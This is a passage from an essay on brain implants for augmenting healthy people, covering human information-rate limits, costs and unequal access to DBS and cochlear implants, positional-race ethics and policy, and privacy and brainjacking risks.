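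Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski dispute the number in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) because it leaves out the continuous control of the body, much of which happens without conscious thought. A person who carries a full cup across a room constantly corrects their balance and grip, but these corrections don't count as decisions in Zheng and Meister's sense. This matters for some kinds of augmentation. An implant that controlled an extra robotic arm might be able to use that fast, automatic control, but only if the brain learned to treat the arm as part of the body.

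The result also depends on how researchers count bits. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites a study in which speech carried about 39 bits per second across 17 languages, because speakers of faster languages pack less information into each syllable. English spoken at 160 words a minute carries 13 bits per second if each character counts as one bit. People read at 28 to 45 bits per second, and their comprehension suffers above that.

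Nearly all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies. Jiang points out that a faster stream of plans or meanings could exist inside the brain without showing up in behaviour, and treats its size as an open question. He still doubts that it is orders of magnitude faster, because brains evolved to control bodies that move at a certain pace. The main brain rhythms have kept similar frequencies across mammals whose brain volumes differ by a factor of thousands.

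Ten bits per second is a rough estimate of the limit on deliberate expression. Even if the true limit were 50 bits per second, an implant might make a healthy person a few times faster at some tasks, but a megabit per second would still be 20,000 times that limit. Human listeners would also limit the gain, because someone who could express 500 words a minute would have to wait for them to catch up. The extra speed would therefore be useful mainly with computers.

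### Bostrom's objection, and the best answers to it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that implants were an unlikely route to much higher intelligence, because surgery is risky and a healthy person can get most of the same benefits, such as internet access, from a device outside the body. The eye already sends the brain roughly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is very good at making sense of them. Sending more data would not help people think faster unless the rest of the brain could process it faster too.

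His argument is strongest against implants that only move information in and out, and weaker against an implant that does something eyes, hands and a screen can't. Such an implant might, for example, directly help the hippocampus form memories. But in the memory experiments, stimulation gave little or no benefit to patients whose memory was already good.

A healthy person might also gain speed from an interface that reads inner speech, because people may be able to form sentences in their heads faster than they can say them. Harrell's results show that some of the delay is physical. When he stopped trying to make a sound and only mouthed the words, his speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50. But he has a disease that makes speaking exhausting, so a healthy person would probably gain much less.

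A device that decodes inner speech must also identify which words the user wants to send. People silently read signs, rehearse replies and think of remarks they would never make aloud. Jiang argues that a word active in the brain becomes an expression only when the user selects and confirms it. Software that predicts the next word, as a phone does, can reduce the number of confirmations, which could make communication faster. If the software suggests too much, though, users end up approving its sentences instead of composing their own.

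Implants might also provide new senses. In *Perceiving invisible light through a somatosensory cortical prosthesis* (2013), Thomson, Carra and Nicolelis connected an infrared detector on a rat's head to electrodes in the part of its cortex that handles touch. The rats learned to find infrared sources, and the same neurons still responded to their whiskers. So an adult brain can learn to use a signal that its species never had. But Bostrom argued that if the brain can learn to read a new pattern, engineers could present that pattern to the eyes or ears instead. For example, a person who wants to see infrared can use a camera. An implanted sense would leave the eyes free, but so would a vibrating belt, although it would convey the signal more crudely.

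Links between brains are the most ambitious proposal. Erler and Müller note that both the American and the Chinese military have reportedly looked into sending thoughts directly between soldiers. In *BrainNet* (2019), a team at the University of Washington connected healthy people in groups of three without surgery. Two members of each group could see the whole screen of a Tetris-like game and used brain signals to tell the third whether to rotate the falling block. Magnetic pulses delivered each answer, which the third person perceived as a flash of light or no flash. The groups got it right about 81% of the time, but each answer was only a yes or no, which the players could have said aloud in less than a second.

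A much richer link might let people share an image or a half-formed idea that they can't put into words. No experiment has come close to this in people, so Bostrom's objection doesn't rule it out. Such a link would have to overcome the differences between one brain and another, and it would be useful only to people whose friends or colleagues also had the implant, as Musk told Fridman.

### Why nobody can download a language

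Knowledge can't be copied from one brain to another the way a file is copied between computers, because brains have no common format for storing it. A person's knowledge of Portuguese lies in the strengths of an enormous number of connections between neurons, which formed in a particular order as that person learned. Another person has different neurons with different connections, so there is no matching set to copy those strengths into.

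Even a single fact is hard to separate from the rest of what a person knows. To know that Lisbon lies on the Tagus, someone has to connect it with their knowledge of cities, rivers and perhaps a holiday in Portugal. A book can convey the fact to millions of people because each reader fits it into what they already know. A device that wrote the fact directly into a brain would have to identify the right connections between neurons in that particular brain and change them without disturbing others. Today's electrodes can't set the strength of selected individual connections.

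The code also shifts within a single brain. Hahn and colleagues compared how recorded signals related to intended movement on different days. On eight of 11 arrays, the patterns from days up to a month apart had a correlation above 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. They were similar enough to reuse a decoder for a while, but far from identical. These signals were also for moving a cursor, which is much simpler than knowing a language. Some of the drift may come from electrodes moving or from users imagining the movement differently.

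Brains have a lot in common. The area for touch in the hand is in roughly the same place in everyone, and Neuralink pre-trains its decoders on thousands of hours of recordings, which it would have no reason to do if every brain were entirely different. Shared patterns could shorten calibration and may help researchers decode some kinds of meaning, but they are probably much too coarse for copying a specific memory.

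Physical skills are even harder to copy, because they depend partly on the body. Jiang notes that a pianist's cortical activity fits the size of her hands, the strength of her muscles and how she corrects her mistakes. Someone with shorter fingers would miss the keys if given the same pattern. Stimulation might help that person learn the piano faster by giving better feedback or making the brain more receptive, but they would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write purely factual knowledge, so the case against copying facts rests on the lack of a common format, not on differences between bodies.

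An implant could instead let its user look up facts very quickly in an external store, without having learned them. Bostrom considered the possibility that the brain would gradually learn to use a permanent implant's signals, as a baby learns to use its eyes. Many people would find such an implant useful, but most of them already carry a phone that can look up facts.

### What a phone already provides

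Erler and Müller distinguish an enhancement, which changes how a person functions, from a tool, which does part of the work. A calculator, for example, is a tool because it gives the right product without making the user better at multiplication. Their broader term, "intellectual augmentation", covers both, and includes AI advisers such as virtual assistants and systems that help doctors diagnose patients. General-purpose AI assistants now handle a much wider range of tasks, from translation to drafting contracts.

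For someone who only wants a correct answer, how much time an implant would save compared with a phone matters far more than whether it counts as a tool or an enhancement. Suppose a person asks an assistant a 20-word question aloud, which takes 7.5 seconds at conversational speed. She reads the 150-word answer in about 38 seconds and thinks about it for another 30. Ignoring the assistant's response time, the exchange takes about 75 seconds. An implant that sent her question instantly would save about a tenth of that time. To save more, it would have to speed up her understanding or her thinking, and nobody knows how to build a device that does either.

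An AI assistant therefore already provides most of what people hope to get from faster access to information. It can also reduce how much a person needs to communicate. Booking a train on a website might take 40 clicks and several typed fields, while "book the same train as last Friday" takes about three seconds to say. As assistants get better at working out what people want from a few words, a faster channel for sending instructions becomes less valuable.

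A phone can't directly improve the user's own attention, memory or mood, and it can't help in an exam where phones are banned. Some companies sell headbands that are supposed to train attention by measuring brain activity through the scalp, but Erler and Müller report doubts about whether they measure it reliably. An implant would get a clearer signal, but something would still have to respond when the user was distracted, and a phone that buzzed might be enough for that.

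The best case for augmenting healthy people therefore depends on stimulating the brain rather than reading from it. A stimulator that reliably kept a tired person alert, or helped someone with a good memory remember more, would offer something an external assistant can't. It would also carry the risks of stimulation to mood and judgement.

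## How the gains could go mainly to the wealthy

If an implant did make healthy people more alert or better at remembering, buyers would have to pay for the device, brain surgery, years of adjustments and eventually a replacement. Deep brain stimulation and cochlear implants are the closest products already on sale, so their prices give a rough idea of what augmentation might cost.

### The price over five years and over fifty

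*Cost-effectiveness and threshold analysis of deep brain stimulation vs. treatment-as-usual* (Kabotyanski, Najera and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of five years of deep brain stimulation (DBS) for severe depression, using the 2023 rates of Medicare, the US public insurer for people over 65 and some disabled people. DBS for depression is still experimental, so the figures come from a model rather than patients' bills.

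| Item | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Consultation and scans | $409 |
| Electrodes and stimulator | $2,731 |
| Pulse generator implant | $20,379 |
| Hospital fees | $2,607 |
| 54 visits to adjust the settings | $3,398 |
| **Total with a rechargeable battery** | **$29,524** |
| Three replacements of a non-rechargeable generator | $91,043 |
| **Total with a non-rechargeable battery** | **$120,567** |

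Replacements account for three-quarters of the higher total. A private customer would probably pay more than either figure, because Medicare usually pays less than private insurers do.

*Budget impact analysis of deep brain stimulation devices with different longevity* (Sensi, Antenucci and colleagues, 2026) studied 94 Parkinson's patients at a hospital in Ferrara, Italy. With non-rechargeable devices, the first procedure cost €18,100 and each replacement €15,700, and the batteries lasted 3.8 years on average. Rechargeable devices cost €25,400 at first and €23,000 to replace, but manufacturers expect most of them to last about 15 years.

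At those prices, a healthy 25-year-old who kept a stimulator until 75 would need three replacements of a 15-year device. The total would be

$$€25{,}400 + 3 \times €23{,}000 = €94{,}400,$$

before hospital stays and complications. With batteries that lasted 3.8 years, she would need 13 replacements and pay about €222,000. These operations replace only the generator in the chest. If the electrodes wore out as well, she would need more brain surgery.

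If augmentation cost no more than DBS, €94,400 spread over 50 years would be less than €1,900 a year, which many people in rich countries spend on a car. Many people who aren't millionaires could then afford it, but it would still exclude people without savings or credit, and most of the world's population. A new device with few users and no competitors could cost far more.

Cochlear implants are expensive to buy and maintain. *Hearing Parents' Voices* puts the price of implantation in the United States at $30,000 to $50,000, excluding rehabilitation and replacement parts. *A descriptive cost comparison of Listening and Spoken Language* reports that users in South Africa need an upgrade every three or four years, which costs 180,000 to 213,000 rand (roughly $10,000 to $12,000) in private care and somewhat less in public hospitals.

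Insurers pay much of the cost for patients, but they would have little reason to pay for a healthy person. Medicare, for example, generally covers only what is reasonable and necessary to diagnose or treat an illness or injury. Even for patients, upgrades can be hard to justify. An Australian analysis described in *Evaluating the Clinical- and Cost-Effectiveness of Cochlear Implant Sound Processor Upgrades* found that new sound processors were worth their cost only to avoid complete device failure. Someone who wanted a slightly faster memory implant would presumably have to pay for each new model themselves, so wealthier people could keep an advantage even among those who already had implants.

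### Who gets an implant today

The largest gaps in access to cochlear implants are between countries. In low-income countries, fewer than 1% of the people who could benefit have an implant, according to *Equitable access to cochlear implants*. Cost is a major reason, but these countries also lack hospitals and trained staff. Access is better in the United States, but until about a decade ago only around 6% of eligible adults there had an implant.

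Even free treatment doesn't guarantee equal access. Britain's National Health Service pays for cochlear implants. In *Socioeconomic and ethnic disparities associated with access to cochlear implantation*, Swords, Ghedia and colleagues (2024) identified 6,171 adults whose hearing tests qualified them for an assessment. Staff had told 35.7% of them that they might be eligible and had referred only 9.7%. Compared with people in the poorest tenth of neighbourhoods, people in four of the less deprived tenths had about twice the odds of a referral. Asian and Black patients were less likely than White patients to be told that they might qualify.

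A much larger American study found a gap by race but little sign of one by neighbourhood. *Access and Attrition Across Audiology and Cochlear Implant Care Among Older Adults* (Patel, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 1.46 million people aged 65 or over with hearing loss in both ears. Among them, 0.72% of White patients had implant surgery, compared with 0.42% of Black and Asian patients. Black patients were more likely than White patients to have a hearing test, so they fell behind later, at the assessment and surgery stages. People from the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods made up 27% of both the whole group and those who had surgery. The records don't include the severity of each person's hearing loss, so different needs could explain part of the racial gap.

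The racial gap in DBS is wider. *Racial disparities in access to DBS* (Frassica, Kern and colleagues, 2023) found that 91% of 3,869 Medicare patients who received it were White, compared with about 75% of everyone on Medicare. Black people made up 10% of Medicare's members but just over 1% of the DBS patients. Frassica works for Abbott, which sells DBS systems, but other researchers have found similar gaps. *Exploring deep brain stimulation willingness in Black individuals with Parkinson's disease* reports that Black patients with the disease are five to eight times less likely than White patients to have DBS, and that a difference remains after adjusting for income, age and insurance. Money seems to matter too. *A systematic review of health disparities research in deep brain stimulation surgery* includes a study of more than 665,000 Medicare patients in which those living outside the richest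 quarter of neighbourhoods were less likely to receive DBS.

The pattern for income was the opposite at one hospital. *Access to movement disorders care and advanced surgical therapies* (Alderete, Madera and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of about 3,300 patients at the University of California, Los Angeles, roughly one in eight of whom had DBS. Patients on Medi-Cal, California's insurance for people with low incomes, had 1.5 times the odds of surgery of patients with commercial insurance, and patients from poorer neighbourhoods also had higher odds. Alderete and colleagues suspect that doctors elsewhere send poorer patients to the hospital mainly when they need surgery, while richer patients also go there for routine care. If so, we can learn little from the result about poorer patients who never reach the hospital.

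Among insured patients in rich countries, then, race predicts access more consistently than income does. This may be because insurance pays for most of the operation, so access depends more on whether a doctor mentions the treatment and makes the referral. Healthy people buying augmentation would have no insurer to pay for it, so income would probably matter more for them than it does for these patients. Even if a government made augmentation free, there might still be racial and regional gaps like those Britain has with cochlear implants.

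### Would implants become as cheap as phones?

The philosophers Allen Buchanan, Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg argue that unequal access at the start is a weak reason to oppose enhancement. Useful technologies often begin as luxuries and become cheap, and governments can speed this up. The first handheld mobile phone sold in the United States cost about $4,000 in 1983, and some of the poorest people in the world now own much better phones.

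Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, accept that this happened with phones but doubt that it always does. Many people still have no laptop, for example. The history of cochlear implants supports their doubts. The implants have been sold since the 1980s, in a large market with several manufacturers, yet implantation still costs tens of thousands of dollars in the United States. *Integrating Computational Modelling into the Ecosystem of Cochlear Implantation* attributes the high price to sophisticated technology, rigorous testing and the manufacturers' operating costs.

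Cochlear implants may be too pessimistic a guide to future prices, because insurers often pay for them and patients have little reason to shop around. Laser eye surgery is a better test of a consumer market, since most patients pay for it themselves. In the United States it has cost around $2,000 an eye since about 2000, so its price has fallen after inflation, but by far less than the price of computing. An operation requires a surgeon, nurses and a room, and their costs don't fall as quickly as computing costs do. The chip in a brain implant may well become as cheap as the chip in a phone, but it is only a small part of the total cost.

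The number of surgeons also sets a limit. Suppose a country with 260 million adults has 4,000 neurosurgeons, and each of them finds time for two augmentation operations a week, 45 weeks a year. All these figures are round numbers chosen for illustration. Together the surgeons could implant 360,000 people a year, and reaching a tenth of the adults would take

$$\frac{26{,}000{,}000}{360{,}000} \approx 72\ \text{years}.$$

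The first recipients would need replacements long before then. Those operations would also require the same surgeons who treat tumours, strokes and injuries, so patients could wait longer because healthy people were buying implants. Specialists who adjust the devices are scarce too. Alderete and colleagues note that the United States already has too few neurologists specializing in movement disorders.

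Neuralink's robot already inserts the threads, and if a machine could safely do nearly the whole operation under a technician's supervision, the number of neurosurgeons would matter much less. The price of a device that worked without surgery could fall more like the price of phones. But for implants placed by surgeons as they are today, the price seems more likely to fall slowly and only partway.

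### How much a head start is worth

While prices fall, some people have the device and others wait. Suppose two groups start with equal incomes. The first group gets an implant that makes its income grow an extra 3% a year. The second group gets the same implant $L$ years later, and from then on both groups' incomes grow at the same rate. When the second group starts, the first group's income is

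$$R = (1 + 0.03)^L$$

times as large. After a 10-year delay, $R$ is 1.34. After 30 years it is 2.43. Mobile phones took roughly 20 years to go from the first handset to most American adults, and a delay of that length gives 1.81. Because both groups then grow equally fast, the gap never closes, even though everyone now has the device. If the gains really do compound, a promise that the technology will eventually become cheap doesn't deal with the inequality that builds up in the meantime.

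Early users' lead would keep growing only if the gain compounded. If the implant raised income by 3% once, instead of by 3% every year, early users would be 3% ahead however long the others waited, and would lose that lead once the others got the implant too. For the gain to compound, the device would have to keep making its users more productive, or the users would have to invest their extra earnings. Gordon and Seth worry about the second possibility, in which cognitive advantages bring wealth that buys further cognitive advantages, until the others can no longer catch up.

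No experiment supports a figure near 3% a year for healthy people. The memory gains in patients were temporary, and they were small in those whose memory was already good. The model also leaves out an advantage of waiting. A person who bought the first version might have an outdated device surrounded by scar tissue, while a later buyer got a better one in an untouched brain, which could shrink or even reverse the early users' lead. The calculation shows how much a delay would matter if the advantage grew over time, but it isn't evidence that the advantage would grow.

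### When everybody pays and nobody gets ahead

Some advantages take something from other people. Suppose Ana and Ben compete for the same work, and the money, pain and surgical risk of augmentation add up to a loss of 2 units for each person who gets it. If only one of them is augmented, that person takes work worth 5 units from the other. If both are, they split the work as before.

In this first version, augmentation is purely positional, meaning it changes who gets the work without making anyone better at it. In a second version, each user also gains 3 units that are not taken from anyone else, perhaps because a better memory makes life more fulfilling.

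| | Purely positional | With an absolute gain of 3 per user |
|---|---|---|
| Neither augments | Ana 0, Ben 0 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |
| Only Ana augments | Ana +3, Ben −5 | Ana +6, Ben −5 |
| Both augment | Ana −2, Ben −2 | Ana +1, Ben +1 |

In the purely positional version, if Ben does not augment, Ana gets 3 by augmenting and 0 by not augmenting. If Ben augments, she gets −2 by augmenting and −5 by not augmenting. She does better with the implant whatever he does, and the same is true for him, so both have the operation and end up 2 units worse off than if neither had. With the absolute gain, they also both augment, but each ends up 1 unit better off than if neither had.

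Ana and Ben behave the same way in both versions. An implant could therefore sell to millions of people who each made a sensible choice and still leave all of them worse off, so no one could tell from sales figures whether it was doing any good.

If Ben can't afford the operation, he is left with −5 in either version, which is his worst result. The absolute gain doesn't help him, because Ana gets all of it.

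Optimists reply that non-users can benefit too. Buchanan compares enhancement with literacy, which is more valuable to each reader because other people can also read, and a more capable scientist might develop treatments for everyone. Suppose Ana's implant helps her find a drug worth 6 units to Ben. He would then finish at +1 despite losing his work to her. How often this would happen depends on how people used their implants. A researcher who cured a disease would help millions of strangers, while a trader who reacted a millisecond sooner would mostly take money from other traders. Most jobs involve both kinds of gain, and nobody can measure the mix until such implants exist.

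### Pressure from employers, schools and armies

If an employer promoted whoever produced most, the competition between Ana and Ben could make implants a requirement in practice, even if nobody was ordered to have surgery. The Next Web's *Brain-computer interfaces could create a new digital divide* suggests that companies could also pay for their most valued staff's implants and expect everyone else to compete without them. The article relies heavily on the founder of a neurotechnology company and reads partly as promotion, but the incentive is plausible. The best-paid employees would then get implants for free, while a cleaner who wanted one would have to pay for it herself.

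Competition for scarce school places could also push parents to buy augmentation for their children. If a university admits the top 1,000 candidates, it would admit the same 1,000 people if every candidate's memory improved by the same amount. The parents of any one child would still have a reason to buy the improvement. They would be choosing surgery for a child who was too young to consent and whose brain was still developing.

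In armies, the state would pay, so access would depend on rank and role instead of wealth. Soldiers also have less freedom to refuse. American air force pilots have taken amphetamines on long missions under a policy that was formally voluntary, although a commander could ground a pilot who declined. An implant would be much harder to stop using than a pill. If one country's augmented soldiers controlled drones faster, its rivals would be in the same position as Ana and Ben. There is also no government above these countries that could easily enforce an agreement to stop.

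### How a society could lose the way back

This kind of competition could make augmentation socially irreversible. Once Ana and Ben both have implants, either one who gives theirs up alone loses 5 units of work and falls from −2 to −7. They could agree to stop together, but this would not return them to zero, because they would save only the future upkeep and not the money already spent on surgery. If removal cost more than that upkeep, both would keep a device that neither would have wanted if the other hadn't bought one. Preventing a wasteful race could therefore be much cheaper than reversing it.

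The change would go further across a whole society as institutions adapted. Employers might redesign jobs around the speed of augmented workers. Schools might stop teaching skills that implants had taken over, and after a generation few people could teach them. If a government then discovered a long-term danger, it couldn't simply switch the devices off, because hospitals and power companies would depend on staff who had never worked without them.

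Gordon and Seth describe a related risk that equal access would make worse. Users might learn to think in whatever way the interface handles best, and economic pressure could force reluctant people to do the same. Over time, people would think more alike, and society might have fewer sources of new ideas. Rich buyers might avoid this by paying for implants fitted to their own habits of thought. Users might keep their old ways of thinking alongside the new ones, as people who learn a second language usually keep their first, but Gordon and Seth consider it unwise to assume so without research.

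Societies have come to depend on cars and the internet, mostly without anyone planning it. They could come to depend on implants in a similar way, though this is still conjecture, and anyone who then wanted to give up an implant would also need an operation.

### Equal rights between unequal minds

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that biotechnology could undermine the belief in human equality. People have always differed in intelligence and strength, but liberal democracies treat these differences as minor compared with what everyone shares. He feared that if some people could buy abilities far beyond the normal range, they might claim greater rights, and others might find it hard to insist that they were still equals.

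Buchanan replies in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that moral status works like a threshold. A being that can reason about how to act and answer for its choices is a person, and being cleverer doesn't make it more of a person. A professor of physics has no greater right to life than a bus driver. By this reasoning, an augmented person would have extra abilities but the same basic rights as everyone else.

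This answers the claim that augmented people would deserve higher status, but Buchanan recognized that it doesn't show they would respect everyone else's. He also worried that people without augmentation could be excluded from shared work and institutions. If the most productive people organized the economy around abilities that others lacked, the others could keep every legal right and still have no useful role, much as someone who can't read struggles in an office.

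The bioethicist Daniel Wikler warned that cognitive augmentation could threaten ordinary adults' legal rights. Societies already limit the freedom of people they judge incompetent, such as young children or adults with severe dementia, and where they draw the line depends partly on how complicated life is. If augmented people made contracts and financial products too complex for ordinary adults, they might sincerely conclude that ordinary adults needed guardians. The threshold for competence could then rise even if everyone still agreed that a threshold should decide who is competent.

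Implants have one advantage over altered genes in that children don't inherit them. Each generation would have to buy its own, so a family that lost its money would also lose its lead, and no lineage of superior people could arise by birth alone. But families also pass on houses, savings and contacts, and one that could pay for surgery in each generation might keep its lead for a century, as some families do with private schooling.

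Race makes the concern about equal standing more serious. *The neuroethics of enhancement*, from the International Neuroethics Society, outlines panel speaker Ian Peebles's view that the history of race and of supposed cognitive differences between races gets too little attention in arguments based on general well-being. If access to augmentation followed the same pattern as access to DBS, White people would be much more likely to have it. People who already believed in innate racial differences might treat any resulting difference in performance as proof, even though it would come from unequal access to surgery.

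Veit (2018), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Threat of Inequality*, argues that inequality is a reason to design policy carefully but not to prohibit cognitive enhancement. He accepts that a very strong egalitarian could resist his criticisms, but thinks this may be a weakness of strong egalitarianism. The familiar objection to strong egalitarianism is that it would justify making some people worse off even when nobody else gained. For example, banning an implant that cured forgetfulness in some people and harmed no one would make people more equal only by keeping more of them forgetful.

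That objection is much weaker if the benefit is positional. In the first version of Ana and Ben's competition, a ban leaves each of them 2 units better off than a free market does, so even someone who cares nothing about equality could support it. In the second version, the same ban leaves each of them 1 unit worse off. Much of the disagreement about banning augmentation is therefore about which version is closer to the truth. The rest is about equal standing, because people could be harmed by losing their place as equals even if their incomes rose.

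### What the public expects

In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, years before Neuralink implanted its device in a person, nearly three-quarters of American adults said that brain chips would increase inequality because at first only the wealthy would be able to get them. About two-thirds said they wouldn't want such an implant themselves. In a survey Pew published in 2022, 56% thought widespread use of chips for faster and more accurate thinking would be bad for society, and 13% thought it would be good.

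Both surveys were about a hypothetical product and predate Neuralink's human trials. A person who rejects an implant in a survey might reconsider after losing a promotion to someone who has one. The surveys are better evidence of distrust about who would benefit than of how many people would eventually buy an implant.

### Rights, subsidies and bans

The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, the ethicist Sara Goering and their colleagues warned in *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (2017) that pressure to adopt augmenting technologies could change social norms and create new forms of discrimination. They called for national and international guidelines limiting which of these technologies people can use and in what settings. Yuste later campaigned for "neurorights", including a right to fair access to mental augmentation.

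It is unclear what this right would require. Obliging governments to provide an implant to anyone who wanted one would be extremely expensive, while only stopping sellers from discriminating wouldn't help people who couldn't pay. Bublitz, who prefers to rely on existing rights, has warned that adding new human rights too freely can weaken the old ones. A right to augmentation also assumes that augmentation is worth having, but in the purely positional case, fair access would leave both Ana and Ben at −2.

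In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, which calls on governments to keep neurotechnology affordable and inclusive and advises against non-therapeutic use in children and young people. The advice on children would address the most troubling kind of school competition, but the recommendation isn't binding. *Delivering Responsible Neurotechnologies Governance* (Andrew, 2025), a Geneva Academy working paper, adds that people who choose not to be enhanced need protection from discrimination. A policy concerned only with access could easily overlook them.

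Subsidies could help people who want an implant but can't afford one. At the Medicare rates for a rechargeable DBS system, five years of augmentation for 26 million Americans, a tenth of adults, would cost

$$26{,}000{,}000 \times \$29{,}524 \approx \$770\ \text{billion},$$

or more than $150 billion a year. A public health system would have to weigh this against treatments for people who are ill. Faden and Powers, in *Biotechnology, Justice and Health*, ask when justice obliges a society to provide a new technology such as DBS, which could greatly improve well-being but also widen the differences in it. For a device that offered a healthy person only a slight improvement, the obligation would be hard to defend while patients who need DBS still go without.

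A smaller subsidy might be easier to justify. Elfferich (2021), in *Social Justice Theories as the Basis for Public Policy*, argues that healthy people with lower cognitive abilities should be able to get enhancing drugs. She draws on the economist Amartya Sen's idea that justice depends on what people are able to do and be. If implants worked as the memory experiments suggest, people with lower abilities would gain the most, so a programme targeted at them could narrow differences in ability at a fraction of the cost.

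*Enhancing equality* goes further and proposes giving enhancement to people from disadvantaged backgrounds while forbidding it to people from privileged ones. This would use a positional advantage to reduce inequality. But officials would have to decide who counts as privileged, and rich people could get implants abroad, as Phil Kennedy did in Belize. The first healthy people to get implants would also face poorly understood surgical and psychological risks, and under this policy all of them would come from poorer backgrounds.

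A complete ban on augmentation would be hard to enforce even within one country. American doctors can generally use an approved device for purposes that the regulator hasn't approved, so a cooperative surgeon could give a healthy executive a memory implant meant for dementia patients. Gordon and Seth expect that separating medical use from enhancement will be very difficult in practice. They also point out that someone seeking relief from paralysis might reasonably see rules written for healthy users as an obstruction.

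Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, with their colleague Tony Cole, proposed a way to shorten the delay instead. An international body would encourage inventors to spread important innovations more quickly, partly through prizes. As a last resort, it could license a patented technology to other producers and compensate the owner. Under the 3% assumption, cutting the delay from 30 years to 10 would reduce the early users' lead from 2.43 times to 1.34 times. However, implants require surgeons, and licensing more producers wouldn't increase the number of surgeons, so this remedy would work much better for headsets.

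Rules aimed at the competition itself look more practical. Since 2006, Wisconsin has prohibited employers from requiring microchip implants, and other states have passed similar laws. Governments could extend these laws to brain implants and stop employers from asking about them, except where a job's safety depends on the answer. Universities could set exams that don't reward a small gain in recall. Augmented workers could still produce more, but these measures would reduce what people lose by refusing surgery.

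Regulators could also ask sellers to show that a device benefits users in ways that don't depend on outperforming others. In a trial of an alertness implant, for instance, researchers could count users' mistakes on long shifts as well as compare their performance with that of colleagues. Fewer mistakes by a night nurse would help her patients even if every other nurse on the ward had the same device.

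## Outside control of a device that reads and writes

An implant that keeps a night nurse alert would run on software she didn't write, and her employer, the manufacturer or a stranger might find a way to change how it worked. To do so, they would need control of at least one part of the system connecting her neurons to the manufacturer's servers.

| Part | What it does | Who usually has power over it |
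|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | Fix which neurons are within reach | The surgeon, during the operation |
| Implant software | Sets what the device records and the most current it can deliver | The manufacturer, through updates |
| Radio link | Carries data and commands through the skin | The manufacturer, and anyone who gets past its protections |
| Phone or computer | Runs the app | The user or a carer, and the company behind the operating system |
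| Decoder | Turns signals into words or movements | The manufacturer or research team |
| Cloud storage | Keeps recordings | The manufacturer and its hosting company; a court can order access |
| Stimulation settings | Set the strength and timing of pulses | A doctor, the patient within limits, or software in a closed loop |

Someone who took over a read-only implant could misuse the recordings or falsify the output, which would be dangerous if the output steered a wheelchair. They couldn't stimulate the brain unless the hardware included a stimulator that the company had left switched off.

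### What a recording gives away

A decoder can use signals from the hand area of the motor cortex to recover the movements someone intends, but a spy would learn almost nothing about the user's politics from those signals.

Speech implants come closer to reading private thought. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Erin Kunz and colleagues studied four people with electrodes in the brain areas that control speech. Imagining a word produced a weaker version of the neural pattern for trying to say it. After training on imagined sentences, a decoder with a vocabulary of 125,000 words got up to 74% of the words right. It also picked up some number words when participants silently counted shapes on a screen, without being asked to count in words. When they thought freely about an open question, the output was mostly nonsense.

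The researchers also tested two protections. They trained a decoder for attempted speech to ignore imagined speech, and built another that stayed locked until the user imagined an unusual password phrase, which it recognized more than 98% of the time. Both protections are software, so whoever controls the decoder can remove them.

Brain scanners can pick up meaning from a much wider area of the brain than an implant can. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin trained decoders on 16 hours of scans from each participant, and the decoders produced rough paraphrases of stories that the person heard or imagined. The decoders failed on people whose scans hadn't been used to train them, and participants could block them by naming animals or telling themselves a different story. Later work cut the training to about an hour, but the person still has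 to lie in a large scanner and cooperate.

CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) raises the possibility that managers could one day use brain data to gain an advantage in pay negotiations. Today's workplace headbands mostly estimate fatigue or focus and can't read a worker's plans. An electric power company in China has reportedly sent workers home because of warnings from sensors in their hats.

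Even a crude estimate can harm someone. ETV Bharat's *UNESCO Recognises Neural Data As Sensitive. What Does It Mean For India?* (2026) gives the example of software that labels a person distracted and a second system that uses the label as evidence that they are unsuitable for a job. The applicant would lose the job even if the label were wrong, and may have agreed to the recording without expecting either inference.

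Removing names from brain recordings may do little to hide whose they are. In the preprint *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) tried to identify people from the internal signals of a decoder trained for another task on scalp-electrode recordings. The right person came up 48.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% by chance. That is far from reliable identification, and the group was only about 15 people, but the decoder had retained personal information that its task didn't require.

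### Why a motor implant can't install a belief

Someone who sent current through electrodes in a user's motor cortex might make his arm twitch, but couldn't make him believe that a politician was honest. Such a belief, like knowledge of a language, depends on connections between neurons that no one can find and set with an electrode.

Stimulating mood or reward circuits could affect choices without such precision. Katherine Scangos and colleagues (2021) treated a woman whose severe depression had not responded to other treatments. They spent ten days testing sites in her brain, then implanted a closed-loop device that detected a pattern linked to her symptoms and responded with six seconds of stimulation at another site, up to 300 times a day. Her depression eased within days. A person who feels hopeful again may take a job or mend a friendship that she would otherwise have given up on, even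 though the stimulation encodes no opinion about either.

If a pulse from the device made one activity feel slightly better each time, the user would probably choose it more often and might believe the preference was her own. In animals and people, stimulating the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuitry, can strengthen or weaken learning from rewards. An outside controller could therefore push someone towards a habit much more easily than towards a specific belief.

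### Intruders

More than 100,000 people had received deep brain stimulation by 2016. *Brainjacking*, a review published that year by Pycroft, Boccard and colleagues, describes a "small but real risk" that someone could take unauthorized control of a stimulator. Its evidence comes from other medical devices. Security researchers had publicly taken control of an insulin pump and a heart defibrillator, and US Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly had his defibrillator's wireless link disabled for fear of assassination. The review cites no attack on a patient's brain stimulator.

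An attacker who switched off a stimulator would often only annoy the patient, who could switch it back on, though some people would have severe rebound symptoms. An attacker could also choose settings that worsened a patient's movement, caused pain, or disturbed mood and impulse control. Pycroft and colleagues worried most that an attacker could use control over reward to train a victim into harmful behaviour. This would be among the hardest attacks to carry out, because the attacker would need access for a long time and a way to watch what the victim did, and few patients had electrodes in the right place.

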